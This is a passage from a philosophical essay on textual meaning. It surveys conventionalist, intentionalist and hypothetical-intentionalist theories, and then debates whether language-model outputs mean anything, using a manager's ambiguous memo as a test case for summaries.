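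Stanley Fish, an American literary theorist, went further. In 1971 he left a reading assignment, a column of linguists' surnames, on a blackboard. His next class had been studying seventeenth-century English religious poetry. He told the students that the column was a poem of that kind, and they interpreted it. They connected "Jacobs" with Jacob's ladder, "Rosenbaum", German for "rose tree", with the Virgin Mary, and "Thorne" with the crown of thorns.

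Fish concluded that the students produced the poetic features by reading the way they knew how to read religious poems, rather than noticing the features first and then deciding that they were looking at a poem. He called a group that shares such reading habits an "interpretive community". On his account, readings aren't arbitrary, because every reader belongs to some community whose habits limit what she can see. But no text is independent of all communities, so no one can use a text to show that one of them is wrong.

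The obvious reply is that the column was a reading assignment and that Fish had misled the second class. Fish could rightly answer that recognizing an assignment also takes training, but that doesn't make the two readings equal. A student in the first class who admired the column as a poem would have arrived the next week without having done the reading. Grüttemeier reports that Fish later changed his mind and adopted an intentionalism very like that of Knapp and Michaels.

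### What language models add to the argument

In 2023 the journal *Critical Inquiry* held an online forum, *Again Theory*, that returned to Knapp and Michaels with language models in mind. The most striking defense of a social account of meaning there was *The Empirical Triumph of Theory* (2023), by Ted Underwood, a literary scholar who works with computational methods. Underwood starts from "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, which held that people use language to convey intentions and model one another's minds. The paper argued that a system trained only on text has no such grounding, and suggested that trying to make one understand language was "misdirected research effort".

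The effort succeeded, and Underwood thinks its success favors theories that treat meaning as collective. The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure distinguished a language, as a shared system, from any particular use of it, and Underwood says a user acts out this distinction with every prompt. Barthes had described writing as a space where earlier writings "blend and clash", and Underwood remarks that this description makes human writing resemble a language model. He finds it ironic that humanists who grew up on Foucault now side with the opposite theory.

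Two years earlier, in *Mapping the latent spaces of culture*, Underwood (2021) had already pointed out that historians find meaning in nursery rhymes, genres and ruins, which never had a single author with a clear purpose. He also described artists who made pictures with the help of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. They found that adding "Unreal Engine" to a request produced a consistent cartoonish style. The effect came from the captions in CLIP's training data, many of which named the game software Unreal Engine, and not from the dictionary meaning of "unreal".

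Underwood adds a qualification that helps the intentionalists. Developers got better results when they trained models to treat a prompt as an instruction from somebody else, as well as to predict the next word. That extra training would have been unnecessary if authors mattered as little as Barthes said. Underwood concludes that even language models need to make inferences about speakers and intentions.

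This evidence shows that patterns of use carry enough information to produce fluent and relevant text without access to any author's mind. That is more than many people expected, and conventionalists can fairly count it as support. But it doesn't decide what fixes the meaning of a particular source. The patterns come from billions of sentences that people wrote in order to say something, so an intentionalist can describe the training text as a record of intentions. Under either theory, we would expect a model trained on it to learn how people use "sanction". Bunz (2026), in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, also warns against inferring too much from the resemblance between model output and human writing. She argues that models calculate meaning in a way that relates to the world very differently from human language.

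Another objection is that models don't write at all, even in Barthes's or Foucault's sense of the word. Inframethodology's *ChatGPT Can’t Write* imagines three bags of paper slips, one with names, one with phrases such as "wants to be a", and one with professions. Drawing a slip from each always gives a sentence that makes sense, but nobody would call the bags a writer. The post argues that Barthes's author has to be alive to write before he can die for the reader's benefit. A commenter replied that Barthes's description of a text as drawing on many cultures' writings seems to fit what a model does.

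The comparison with the bags is too simple, because bags can't answer a question or stay on one subject for a page. But the distinction between producing text and writing it may still be sound. If it is, it limits what we can learn about authors from models. The distinction doesn't affect the manager's memo, which a person wrote.

### Irony, ambiguity and allusion

Irony is the usual test for this view, because an ironic text and a sincere one can use the same words. In 1702 Daniel Defoe published *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters*, a pamphlet that called for savage treatment of Protestants who worshipped outside the Church of England. Defoe was a Dissenter and meant it as a parody, but many readers thought it was sincere. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hirsch used irony as an objection to conventionalism, since only Defoe's intention seems to make the pamphlet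 ironic. Beardsley replied that irony must give readers a chance to understand it, and that if an author can't imagine anyone taking a text ironically, there is no reason to believe it is ironic.

Beardsley's reply deals with irony that nobody could detect, but readers could detect Defoe's. A conventionalist can answer better by appealing to context, such as the sermons Defoe was imitating and the politics of the day. These are public facts, and they make the pamphlet look like a parody without anyone consulting Defoe. Some philosophers think this abandons Beardsley's position, while others, including Stephen Davies, think his position always allowed for context. Without such context, a summarizer would have to report that the pamphlet recommends hanging preachers.

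Conventionalists can handle ambiguity more easily than one might expect. In a poem about lovers parting, John Donne wrote that "Moving of th'earth brings harmes and feares". A critic who knew of Donne's interest in the new astronomy thought this meant the earth's movement around the sun. Wimsatt and Beardsley thought it meant an earthquake. In the poem, people reckon what the movement "did and meant", and the past tense suits an event that is over, whereas the earth never stops going around the sun. The words therefore help to choose between the readings, and the critic went wrong by relying on what Donne liked to read.

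Beardsley believed that looking for the most coherent reading would settle most cases like this. Others who reject appeals to intention let several readings stand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "value-maximizing" theory, on which interpreters should look for the readings that make a work most rewarding, within the limits of convention and perhaps context. This seems sensible for Kafka, but a board member would not want a memo summarized this way.

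Allusion is a harder case for this view. T. S. Eliot's Prufrock says he has heard the mermaids singing, and a song by Donne contains the words "Teach me to heare Mermaides singing". To decide whether Eliot was alluding to Donne, Wimsatt and Beardsley recommended asking whether the poem makes better sense if he was. They doubted that it does, because Donne's mermaids are an example of something impossible and Prufrock's are romantic. A critic could also have written to Eliot, who was still alive, but they thought his answer would have had nothing to do with the poem and would not have settled the question.

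They were right that an allusion adds little to a poem if readers can't use it. But writers are the ones who allude, and Eliot couldn't have alluded to Donne's song if he had never read it. The conventionalist can still say that one line recalls the other. But "Eliot alludes to Donne" is also a claim about what Eliot did, so a summary that includes it needs evidence about him.

### Whether a reader can still get a source wrong

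Conventionalists can easily explain when a summary misrepresents a text. It does so if it reports something that the words, in their context, don't mean. The conventions of the language set this standard, and neither the author nor the summarizer controls it. Conventionalists didn't intend readers' reactions to set it either. In *The Affective Fallacy*, Wimsatt and Beardsley attacked critics who judge a poem by its psychological effects, and said that this ends in "impressionism and relativism". Grüttemeier adds that when they said a poem belongs to the public, they meant an informed and professional public.

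Their standard has the odd result that an author can misrepresent her own text. If the manager tells the board "my memo recommends a penalty", a conventionalist will say that she has described the memo falsely, though she may have correctly reported what she meant.

Barthes's view leaves less room for readers to be wrong. *Texts Without Authors*, a paper on AI-written literature, distinguishes a cautious reading of him, on which the audience collectively generates one meaning, from a radical reading, on which there may be no meaning beyond what each reader makes of the text. On the radical reading, a summarizer who reports one reader's interpretation can't be wrong. *Texts Without Authors* objects that readers clearly can be mistaken. Orwell published *Animal Farm* in 1945, so it isn't an allegory of the 2016 American election, even if a reader can make the parallels fit.

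Fish can explain mistakes, but only relative to a community. A reading is wrong if it breaks the habits of the relevant readers, and somebody has to say who they are. For a memo, they might be the board, the company's staff or competent readers of English in general. They can't be people who have seen only the summary, because then any summary they believed would be accurate. A reader-centered theory therefore needs readers who know the source, and it has to name them before anyone sees the summary.

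### The memo without the manager

For a conventionalist, the good results in the memo make "approve" a much more coherent reading of "sanction", so a summary that says the memo recommends approval is correct. A strict moderate intentionalist agrees, but only because the manager's intention failed. The conventionalist would still call the summary correct if the manager had conveyed the intended meaning some other way, for instance by winking at the chairman.

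The email about the complaint doesn't change this verdict because it is private evidence, but other outside evidence could. Suppose the company's purchasing rules always use "sanction" to mean a penalty, and everyone on the board knows it. Because the board shares this usage, a conventionalist could read the sentence as recommending a penalty, though the rest of the memo would seem too positive for that reading. A model that had only the memo wouldn't know about this usage, so it could misread the memo even while following ordinary English perfectly.

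For Fish, the memo's meaning would depend on its readers. If the board reads memos as most people do, the memo recommends approval. If the purchasing department also received it and usually reads "sanction" as a penalty, then for that department the memo recommends a penalty, and Fish's theory has no neutral position from which to call either group mistaken. The summarizer would have to know whose reading the summary is for. Because a board member requested the summary, "approve" is correct here, but a summary written for the purchasing department could give the opposite meaning and be just as accurate.

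Gadamer would expect the board's reading to change if the complaint came out before the vote. Members would reread the sentence with a new question and might see for the first time that it can be read as a threat. He wouldn't conclude that the memo had meant "penalize" all along, or that the earlier summary had been careless. Barthes and Foucault don't help the board decide how to vote, because Barthes gives no way to choose between actual readers and Foucault wasn't asking what texts mean.

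## The view that an informed reader's best guess at the intention settles it

A board member who reads the memo carefully tries to work out what the manager wants. Hypothetical intentionalists think this is the right way to read, but they deny that the manager's actual wish settles what the memo means. They think the memo means what a suitably informed reader would most reasonably take the manager to have meant, even if that reader is wrong about the manager.

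### Tolhurst and Levinson

William Tolhurst proposed in 1979 that a text means what its intended audience would be justified in taking the author to mean, given what they know as members of that audience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, which recommends that the poor of Ireland sell their children to the rich as food. Swift's readers knew enough about the country and its politics to conclude that he was attacking heartlessness toward the poor. Readers can therefore establish that the pamphlet is a satire without searching Swift's private papers.

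This view may appeal to people who dislike the other two. Under it, irony is still something an author does, and the circumstances of writing are evidence of it. But readers can in principle discover what a text means, so a diary in somebody's attic can't overturn what everyone has reasonably understood. Irvin (2006), in *Authors, Intentions and Literary Meaning*, adds that the view lets a writer use a word in an odd private sense if the text or other public evidence gives readers enough clues. Conventionalists have trouble explaining how a word can mean something that no convention permits.

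Under Tolhurst's version, meaning becomes private again if an author writes for three friends who share a secret. Jerrold Levinson, the American philosopher who has done most to defend the view, therefore replaced the intended audience with an appropriate one, whose members know the public facts about the author and the circumstances of writing. They needn't have every fact in mind. Livingston, in *Arguing over Intentions*, gives the example of a passage in Proust that alludes to one of Molière's lesser-known plays. Many French readers won't remember the play, but any of them could look it up, so the allusion counts.

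Levinson applies his theory to what an author meant to convey, but not to what kind of thing the author meant to produce. A list of groceries that someone wrote as a shopping list is a shopping list and not an experimental story, even if an informed reader would guess otherwise. Livingston doubts that this exception is workable. He imagines a novelist who announces that the heroes of three novels are all one Martian in disguise. The announcement might be about the kind of work he wrote, a trilogy with linked characters, or about what the novels mean, and Levinson's theory would treat it differently in each case. Office documents raise the same difficulty, because whether the manager was making a formal recommendation or thinking aloud concerns both the kind of document and its content.

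### The actual author and the postulated author

Levinson's informed reader guesses what a real person meant. The philosopher Alexander Nehamas, building on an idea of the critic Wayne Booth, developed another version in which the reader constructs an author from the text and asks what that author would mean by it. If a novel reads as an attack on war, this "postulated" author is attacking war, even if the real novelist was a keen militarist.

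Irvin describes the postulated author as resembling the real one but having full command of the language and knowing every connection between the text and other works. On this view, Prufrock's mermaids could allude to the mermaids in Donne's song even if Eliot had never read it. Levinson's position wasn't always clear. He once contrasted what Kafka "the writer" communicates with what Kafka "the person" might oddly have meant, which sounds like the postulated version. But he told Irvin by email that his theory is about the actual author.

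The choice between the versions affects how a reader treats mistakes. Suppose the memo said that costs had fallen by 400 percent, which is impossible. A reader guessing at what the actual manager meant would conclude that the figure was a slip. A reader constructing a postulated author has to explain as much as possible as deliberate, even where an accident is more likely, and might decide that the figure was a joke. This can be a rewarding way to read a poem, but in a summary it would credit the manager with a joke that the manager didn't make. Mikkonen (2009), in *Truth-Claiming in Fiction*, argues that even for some fiction the implied author isn't enough, because readers also care about the claims to truth that a work conveys. A board reads a memo almost entirely for such claims, and it needs a real person to answer for them.

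Conventionalists suspect that the postulated version is the same as their own view. If the postulated author always uses language competently, then she will mean whatever her words conventionally mean in context. Irvin accepts that a sophisticated conventionalism might reach the same result, and doesn't regard this as a criticism. Lin (2018) also finds a resemblance, arguing in *Beardsley and the Implied Author* that Beardsley assumed something very like an implied author when he interpreted fiction.

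### Who the informed reader is

Hulbert's *In Defence of Moderate Actual Intentionalism* (2021) objects that Levinson never makes clear who the informed reader is. In some places Levinson means anyone who knows enough to understand the work, which is circular if understanding the work means grasping its meaning. Elsewhere he appeals to the norms of literary life, which direct readers to the author's other works, the genre and the events of the time. Livingston observes that choosing the audience amounts to choosing the evidence.

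So a language model isn't an informed reader of the memo just because it was trained on a lot of text. It probably has more knowledge of English and supply contracts than any board member, but it may have no information about the falling-out between the manager and the supplier last spring.

Levinson excludes private diaries, and Livingston reports that Levinson also excludes what authors say in interviews about their intentions. In Irvin's less strict summary, readers may consult public statements but don't have to accept them. Actual intentionalists, who think the author's real intention counts, find any such rule arbitrary. Livingston argues that if somebody found Shakespeare's diary, scholars would hardly refuse to read it, or read it and then keep it from affecting their view of the plays.

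The philosopher Noël Carroll, a moderate intentionalist, adds that the line between public and private evidence is blurred, since publishers print diaries. Levinson replied that the public context consists of what the author appears to have wanted readers to know about how the work came to be written, so a diary can stay private evidence even after it is published. This rule suits novelists better than managers, because a manager may want to keep a quarrel quiet and still want the penalty. The board would then have to ignore the quarrel, even though it explains the memo.

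Levinson excludes such evidence because he thinks a literary work should be able to stand alone, without its author there to explain it. But Hulbert notes that hypothetical intentionalists agree that in conversation we may ask a speaker what he meant. A board can likewise telephone the manager, so anyone who extends the theory to memos needs a different reason. Perhaps the best is that people act on documents, so they have to be able to rely on what a document reasonably appears to mean.

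Another of Levinson's rules suits only literature. When the evidence supports two guesses equally, he prefers the one that makes the work artistically better. Stephen Davies objects that readers will then always credit an author with intending the best available reading, which turns the theory into the value-maximizing one. The reply is that an author can try to write an excellent work without foreseeing the best reading of it. The rule would be a mistake in a summary, because a summarizer who always chose the reading that made the manager's argument strongest would hide from the board how weak the memo was.

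### When readers know the guess is wrong

Carroll's main objection is that we want guesses only because they tend to be true. If the diary shows that the best guess was wrong, and what the author meant fits the text well, there seems to be no reason to keep the guess. An intention that nobody had also can't explain why the text is as it is, because it played no part in producing it.

Levinson answers that the best guess determines only what the text means, not what the author meant. This is consistent, and it allows the manager to mean one thing and the memo another. But it doesn't explain why a guess about somebody's mind should determine what a text means once everyone knows the guess is false. The postulated version avoids this problem because it isn't about the real author's mind.

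Philosophers have looked for an example that would decide the matter, and Hulbert reviews several. Gerard Manley Hopkins wrote in a letter that by "fair fall", in a poem about the composer Henry Purcell, he meant "fair fortune befall", and worried that his line allowed another reading. Gary Iseminger thinks readers need the letter to choose between the readings. Levinson thinks a careful reader could infer the intended meaning from Hopkins's style and his well-known admiration for Purcell, so the case doesn't decide between the theories.

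The Italian artist Benedetto Pietromarchi placed two large lit bulbs on platforms in a castle dungeon and explained in interviews that the piece was about childhood. No visitor would have guessed this. But one can just as well say, as Karen Gover does, that he failed to get his meaning into the work.

Hulbert's own example is *Two Faced*, a picture by Matt Sharp, a British artist with Tourette's syndrome. Harsh black lines cross two faces, and an informed viewer might take them to express two sides of Sharp's personality. But Sharp told Hulbert privately that his tics had jerked the pastels across the canvas. Hulbert concludes that hypothetical intentionalists would have to endorse an interpretation they know is wrong. They must give up the claim that Sharp drew the lines on purpose, but that claim is about how he made the picture. The example doesn't settle whether the picture can still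 express a divided personality, which is what the two sides disagree about.

A case from fiction matters more for summaries. Dr. Watson's war wound is in his arm in one Sherlock Holmes story and in his thigh in another. Robert Stecker argues that the stories therefore contradict each other, although the best guess is that Conan Doyle didn't intend a contradiction. A defender can reply that an informed reader would take Watson to have one wound, whose location the stories leave unsettled. That reading does little harm in fiction, but a summarizer who treated a company report the same way might hide a conflict between two profit figures that the reader needed to see. Song (2025), in *Examining Hypothetical Intentionalism*, argues that neither the counterexamples nor the complaint about excluded evidence shows actual intentionalism to be better, though she agrees that hypothetical intentionalism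 has trouble with what is true within a story.

### "Texts Without Authors"

Machine-written literature looks like a good test for the postulated author, because there may be no actual author to make guesses about. *Texts Without Authors* examines which of six theories from Irvin's survey could explain what such a work means. It assumes that models have no intentions, and it denies that the person who writes the prompt is the author, since that person writes none of the text and doesn't know in advance what it will contain.

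The paper first argues that these works are texts. Rocks that the wind arranges into a verse of Shakespeare only look like a text. But if an artist photographs them and invites people to read the words, the paper calls the result an "Artificial Text", which has a curator but no author. It presents two examples as having definite meanings. Caroline Bergvall's *Via* sets the first canto of Dante's *Inferno* beside 47 English translations, and is about translation. Stephen Marche's *Death of an Author*, a detective novella written almost entirely with models such as ChatGPT, is about people and AI.

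The paper then eliminates five of the theories:

- Extreme intentionalism and the actual-author version of hypothetical intentionalism both need an author, and there isn't one.
- One kind of moderate intentionalism makes a passage meaningless when the author's intention doesn't fit it, so it would make these works meaningless.
- The kind that falls back on convention becomes conventionalism here.
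- Conventionalism can't explain what a work means as a whole, since no single passage of *Via* would tell a reader that it is about translation.

This leaves the postulated author, who has mastered the language and can intend a meaning for the whole work. The paper considers a possible defence of extreme intentionalism, that machine-written works have no meaning but can have significance for their readers. It responds by comparing the novella with the Beatles' "I Am the Walrus". The song is deliberate nonsense, but the novella has "unintentional meaningfulness" because its sentences follow the conventions of English and tell a story.

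The argument against conventionalism is weak. Beardsley's own test was the coherence of the whole work, not of single passages, and anyone familiar with anthologies knows to compare 48 versions of one canto. The argument also needs examples with less human direction. Bergvall put the translations side by side and Marche used the models to make a book, so an intentionalist can say the works mean what Bergvall and Marche meant by them.

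When the real author is missing, postulating one is not the only option. *The question of AI authorship* (2026) suggests that readers could treat machine-written texts as "open works", Umberto Eco's term for works whose meaning unfolds as people read them. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) considers laws made by an AI without mental states. It concludes that, on a widely held view, they couldn't count as law or be interpreted as law, because there would be no real intention to find.

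Even if the postulated author is the right choice for machine-written novels, that doesn't settle how to read human sources. Four of the six theories failed for those novels only because the author was missing, and that reason doesn't apply to the memo, which has an author.

### The informed reader's verdict on the memo

On Levinson's theory, the memo recommends approving the supplier, because nothing public suggests a complaint. The manager's email doesn't change this, because it wasn't addressed to the board.

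A conventionalist reaches the same verdict but might disagree about whether the manager's personal usage counts. Suppose the board's files contain five earlier memos in which this manager, unlike anyone else at the company, clearly used "sanction" to mean "penalize". For a hypothetical intentionalist, the memos count even if nobody remembers them, because any board member could look them up, and they might outweigh the good results. A model working for one should therefore search the files before it writes the summary. A conventionalist who considers only shared usage would have to ignore the memos.

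The reading "approve" is even better supported if we assume a postulated author, because a writer in full command of English who wanted a penalty would have stated the complaint and chosen a different verb.

If the manager then says at the meeting, "I meant penalize", Levinson's theory implies that the board has learned what the manager meant, but the memo still recommends approval. The board will probably discuss the penalty anyway, because it wants the manager's advice more than a correct reading of the memo.

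### Whether the view is true or only useful

Lamarque, in *Literary Interpretation is Not Just About Meaning*, says that terms such as "hypothetical intentionalism" have gained little traction among literary critics. But the theory describes a careful summarizer quite well. She usually can't reach the author, so she considers the words, who wrote them and for whom, and reports what the author most likely meant. The 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper, in a passage quoted by the LessWrong post *Text generated by an LM is not grounded in communicative intent*, describes readers building a partial model of the writer in this way even when they don't know who the writer is.

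This isn't yet evidence for the theory, because its rivals can describe the same summarizer. An actual intentionalist will say that the summarizer is guessing because she wants to know what the manager really meant. The textbook *Inferring and Explaining* observes that when we are unsure what somebody meant, ideally we ask, and if we can't, we infer it. The guess then looks like a substitute for the author's answer. *Hypothetical Intentionalism*, a 2007 article on the forms of the view, similarly argues that the idea of a "hypothetical" intention confuses what meaning is with how we find out about it.

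If the manager corrects the summarizer before the summary goes out, the summarizer would probably write, "The memo recommends approving the supplier, but the manager says a penalty was intended." Levinson could accept this sentence as it stands. An extreme intentionalist would want the first half changed to "The memo appears to recommend". Few summarizers would care which version they sent, since the board learns what it needs to know from either, so their choice would probably tell us little about which view is right.

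The informed reader is more useful for judging the summarizer than for settling what the memo means. It would be fair to blame the summarizer for ignoring five memos in the files, but not for missing a complaint she had no way of knowing about. An extreme intentionalist can agree with both judgments and still insist that her summary was wrong.

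## Whether a model's output has a meaning, and where it comes from

When a human summarizer writes "The memo recommends approving the supplier", nobody doubts that her sentence means something, so people can argue about whether it is true of the memo. Some philosophers deny that the same sentence means anything when a language model produces it. If they are right, the model's sentence can't be false about the memo, because only a meaningful sentence can be true or false. The manager could still complain about what the sentence led the board to believe, but not that it misstated the memo.

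Most philosophers in this dispute ask only about the words a model produces and set aside whether the model itself means anything. Some think the words mean nothing, and others think they inherit a meaning from human writing. A third group thinks the rules of the language give the words a meaning, whoever or whatever produced them. A fourth thinks the meaning comes from people, who either design models to make statements or pretend that models make them.

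### The argument that outputs are meaningless

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue from two premises:

- Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions.
- Language models don't have such intentions.

If both are true, outputs have no literal meaning, so a critic has to reject one of them.

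To support the premise about words, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that a woman named Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." English has two words spelled "bat", one for a flying mammal and one for a piece of sports equipment. Sita thinks she sees the animal, but everyone else can tell that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners take her to be talking about the cricket bat, which would make her remark true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If that judgment is right, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to understand it differently.

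Many other expressions raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a 130-centimeter five-year-old if the speaker is comparing him with boys his age, but false if she is comparing him with people in general. Even a word with only one meaning in English could mean something else in another possible language. The speaker's intention determines which language she is using, as in Michaels's example of "Gift" on a bottle.

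These intentions needn't be conscious. On this account, Sita implicitly intends to talk about the animal if a thought about the animal leads her to say "bat". The second premise therefore requires that models lack even implicit intentions, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think they do. Before a model processes text, software cuts the text into pieces, often shorter than a word, and gives each piece a number. The software chooses the pieces for efficiency, not meaning, and "bat" gets the same number whichever bat the writer meant. The same kind of network can also learn from protein data or brain scans, and nothing inside it indicates which of these its numbers stand for. And because training rewards a model for predicting the next piece, any implicit intention it has would be an intention to predict.

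They contrast this with a New Yorker who explains how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She understands the question, remembers which train to take, and puts that memory into words. A model, they argue, has no memories of Jackson Heights, only a record of which pieces of text tend to occur together.

The point about "bat" is the weakest part of this case. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that older systems represented each word by one fixed list of numbers, so "bank" had the same list whether it meant the side of a river or a place to keep money. Current models start from such a list but adjust it for each occurrence, using the surrounding words. A model can therefore represent the two meanings of "bat" differently even though it begins with the same number for both.

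Grindrod also answers the argument from prediction by pointing out that statistical analysis can uncover properties that nobody recorded in the data. In one early system, the step from "man" to "woman" had roughly the same direction and length as the step from "king" to "queen", though no one had labeled any word masculine or feminine. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that lists of numbers, like marks on paper, are open to many interpretations, and that representing two senses differently isn't the same as intending one of them. Even if so, they can no longer argue that the information needed to tell the senses apart is missing.

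### Ersatz meaning

If outputs mean nothing, it is puzzling that people understand them and learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with an example they adapt from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. An ant crawling over sand happens to leave a trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window." The ant hasn't said anything. But when Sita comes across the trail, she will probably read it as a sentence and think of whichever bat first comes to mind. In effect she is pretending that a competent speaker of English wrote it, and if questioned, she will agree that the trail means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning a reader assigns through this kind of pretense "ersatz meaning."

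Some ways of assigning meaning to a model's output are more useful than others. Suppose you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it outputs that a bat is a mammal and can fly. If you take "bat" to mean the animal, the answer is relevant and you may learn something. A reader who thought of a cricket bat would learn nothing, but strictly speaking she wouldn't have misunderstood the output, because the output had no meaning of its own.

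A bad summary can still do harm on this view. A board member who assigns the usual ersatz meaning to "The memo recommends approving the supplier" forms a belief about the memo that is true or false like any other.

It also allows some outputs to have a literal meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what Carson meant, because the machine has preserved her text. They could presumably say the same about a passage that a model reproduces exactly. A summary that quoted the manager's sentence would then contain one meaningful sentence surrounded by words that mean nothing, including "The memo says".

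### From the photocopier to the language model

Lederman and Mahowald think the photocopier explains much more than this. They say text has "basic" meaning if an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions produced it, and "derivative" meaning if it gets its meaning through a suitable causal link to text with basic meaning. A photocopy's meaning is derivative. But a photocopier only repeats sentences, while language models produce new ones. Lederman and Mahowald describe several simpler machines to explain how a new sentence could inherit a meaning.

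One of these machines picks single words at random from a collection of human writing and copies them in a row. If it outputs "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, as it would on a photocopy. Its output is nearly all gibberish, but it could produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by chance. Lederman and Mahowald hold that each word would then have a meaning but the sentence as a whole would not, because nothing in the process connected the words to each other. They compare the result to sand that the wind has blown into the shape of a sentence.

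A slightly better machine chooses each word based on the one before it. It might output "Shakespeare wrote plays", because "wrote" often follows "Shakespeare" and "plays" often follows "wrote". They doubt this is enough, since "Shakespeare" and "plays" are connected only through "wrote".

The next machine takes a sentence that somebody wrote and replaces each name in it with another name, drawn at random from the same collection. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might output "Plato was born in 1564". The name comes from one piece of human writing and the structure of the sentence from another. Perhaps nobody has written that sentence before, and it is false, because Plato was born about two thousand years earlier. Lederman and Mahowald still think it is plainly meaningful.

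The name-swapping machine succeeds because it is "causally sensitive" to the structure of what goes into it. As a rough test, a process is causally sensitive to a property if

- it would reliably produce outputs with that property when its input has the property, and
- it would reliably produce outputs without that property when its input lacks it.

The machine that picks single words fails this test for sentence structure, because it produces a jumble whether or not its input consisted of sentences.

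A modern model doesn't start from a ready-made sentence, so it must be sensitive to more than structure. "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but means nothing. Lederman and Mahowald propose "intelligibility" as the further property. A string of words is intelligible in English if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of English. Models seem to be sensitive to this property, since they nearly always produce intelligible text after training on intelligible text, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. The words in an output therefore inherit their meanings from human writing, and intelligibility is the "glue" that joins them into meaningful sentences.

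Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a dilemma about what "understand" means in this definition. If understanding requires only that a reader can assign some meaning to the words, then intelligible outputs may have only ersatz meaning. If it requires the reader's interpretation to match the producer's, then nobody can understand an output, because a model has no interpretation to match.

They also argue that models respond to statistical patterns in text and not at all to what makes it intelligible. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, which has the same grammar as English but in which the words mean very different things. If the community's writing had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on it would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on our writing.

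This test seems too strict, because a photocopier would fail it too. A photocopier responds only to dark and light areas on a page, so it would copy a page of English\* exactly as it copies a page of English. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meanings. If a copy's meaning depends on its source, the two copies mean different things even though they look the same. A defender of derivative meaning can say the same about the two models' outputs.

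### Invented names and borrowed ones

Lederman and Mahowald raise a harder problem for their own account. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who was active in the French Revolution, took part in the work of the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from human writing, because nobody had called him that. In a stricter version of the task, a model has to draw a new picture out of typed characters and then name its parts, which didn't exist until the model drew them.

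Lederman and Mahowald find a difficulty with each group of people whose intentions might supply the missing reference, including those who give feedback during training, the developers, the user and the reader. For instance, they expect that a model would produce equally meaningful names without any human feedback. And if a random process generated the request, the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre, though no user had intended anything.

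One response is to accept that models have intentions. According to "interpretationism", a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behavior well. On that view, a model could name Robespierre in much the way a person would. Lederman and Mahowald count the invented names as some evidence that models have intentions, but they also have some sympathy for a more modest response, that most outputs inherit their meanings and invented names don't refer to anything. The modest response would account for most summaries. It would not easily explain a summary that called the manager's recommendations "the Supplier Accountability Plan" if the manager had never named them.

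Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen offer a different explanation of how models come to use ordinary names. Hattiangadi and Schoubye illustrate it with a student called Lucy, who had never heard of Peano until she read on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, since the proof was Gödel's. She still refers to Peano, though her only belief about him is wrong, because she got his name from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models get their words from the same community. They argue that the forms of words come with histories of meaningful use, and that these histories are enough to fix what the words refer to. This is their reply to the common objection that models have access only to the forms.

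The usual reply comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as before. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to my pet aardvark, I am no longer talking about the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that deferring to a community means having an intention, and that models have none. Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated this objection. They think any such intention must be very slight, perhaps only a general intention to take part in the community's language, and they see no clear argument that models can or can't have one. But such a general intention wouldn't settle which bat Sita was talking about.

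The aardvark example shows that an intention can break the link to the emperor, but not that keeping the link requires one. Steffen Koch, another philosopher, argues that a model's design can keep the link instead, because developers build models to use words as the training texts used them. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects that models don't use words exactly as people do, since a person may call a beach ball red because she can see it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* adds the objection that training treats human writing only as data about which words follow which, much as someone could count the "ands" in Kant without caring what he was saying. This comparison understates what the data contain. The number of "ands" would probably be much the same if Kant had written about something else, but the words that surround "Peano" are there because people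 were writing about Peano.

### The view that the rules of the language are enough

Everyone in that exchange is looking for a substitute for a speaker's intention. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that words don't need a speaker's intention to have their ordinary meaning, even when a person speaks them. They call meaning "a low bar". Saying that an output is meaningful doesn't imply that the model has a mind or that the output is good.

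Their evidence comes from cases where people's words don't match their intentions. A quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" instead. She loses the point because her sentence is false. The sentence still has a meaning, and "rats" still means rats, even though she never intended to use the word. Similarly, a doctor texts a nurse, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", when he meant to text his child. If the nurse then tests the patient, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions. If meaning required the right intention, she would have had no instructions to follow.

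Stone and Stojnić need another way to tell words from marks that only look like words, and they base it on how people produce speech. According to psychologists' models, a thought activates several related entries in a speaker's mental dictionary, and the speaker says the most active one. Sometimes that is the wrong entry, and the speaker says "tennis bat" instead of "tennis racket". On Stone and Stojnić's theory, the word a speaker utters is the entry selected this way, and its history, going back to whoever coined it, makes it that word. The "racket" used in tennis, for example, goes back through French and Latin names for games to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while "racket" meaning noise began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound.

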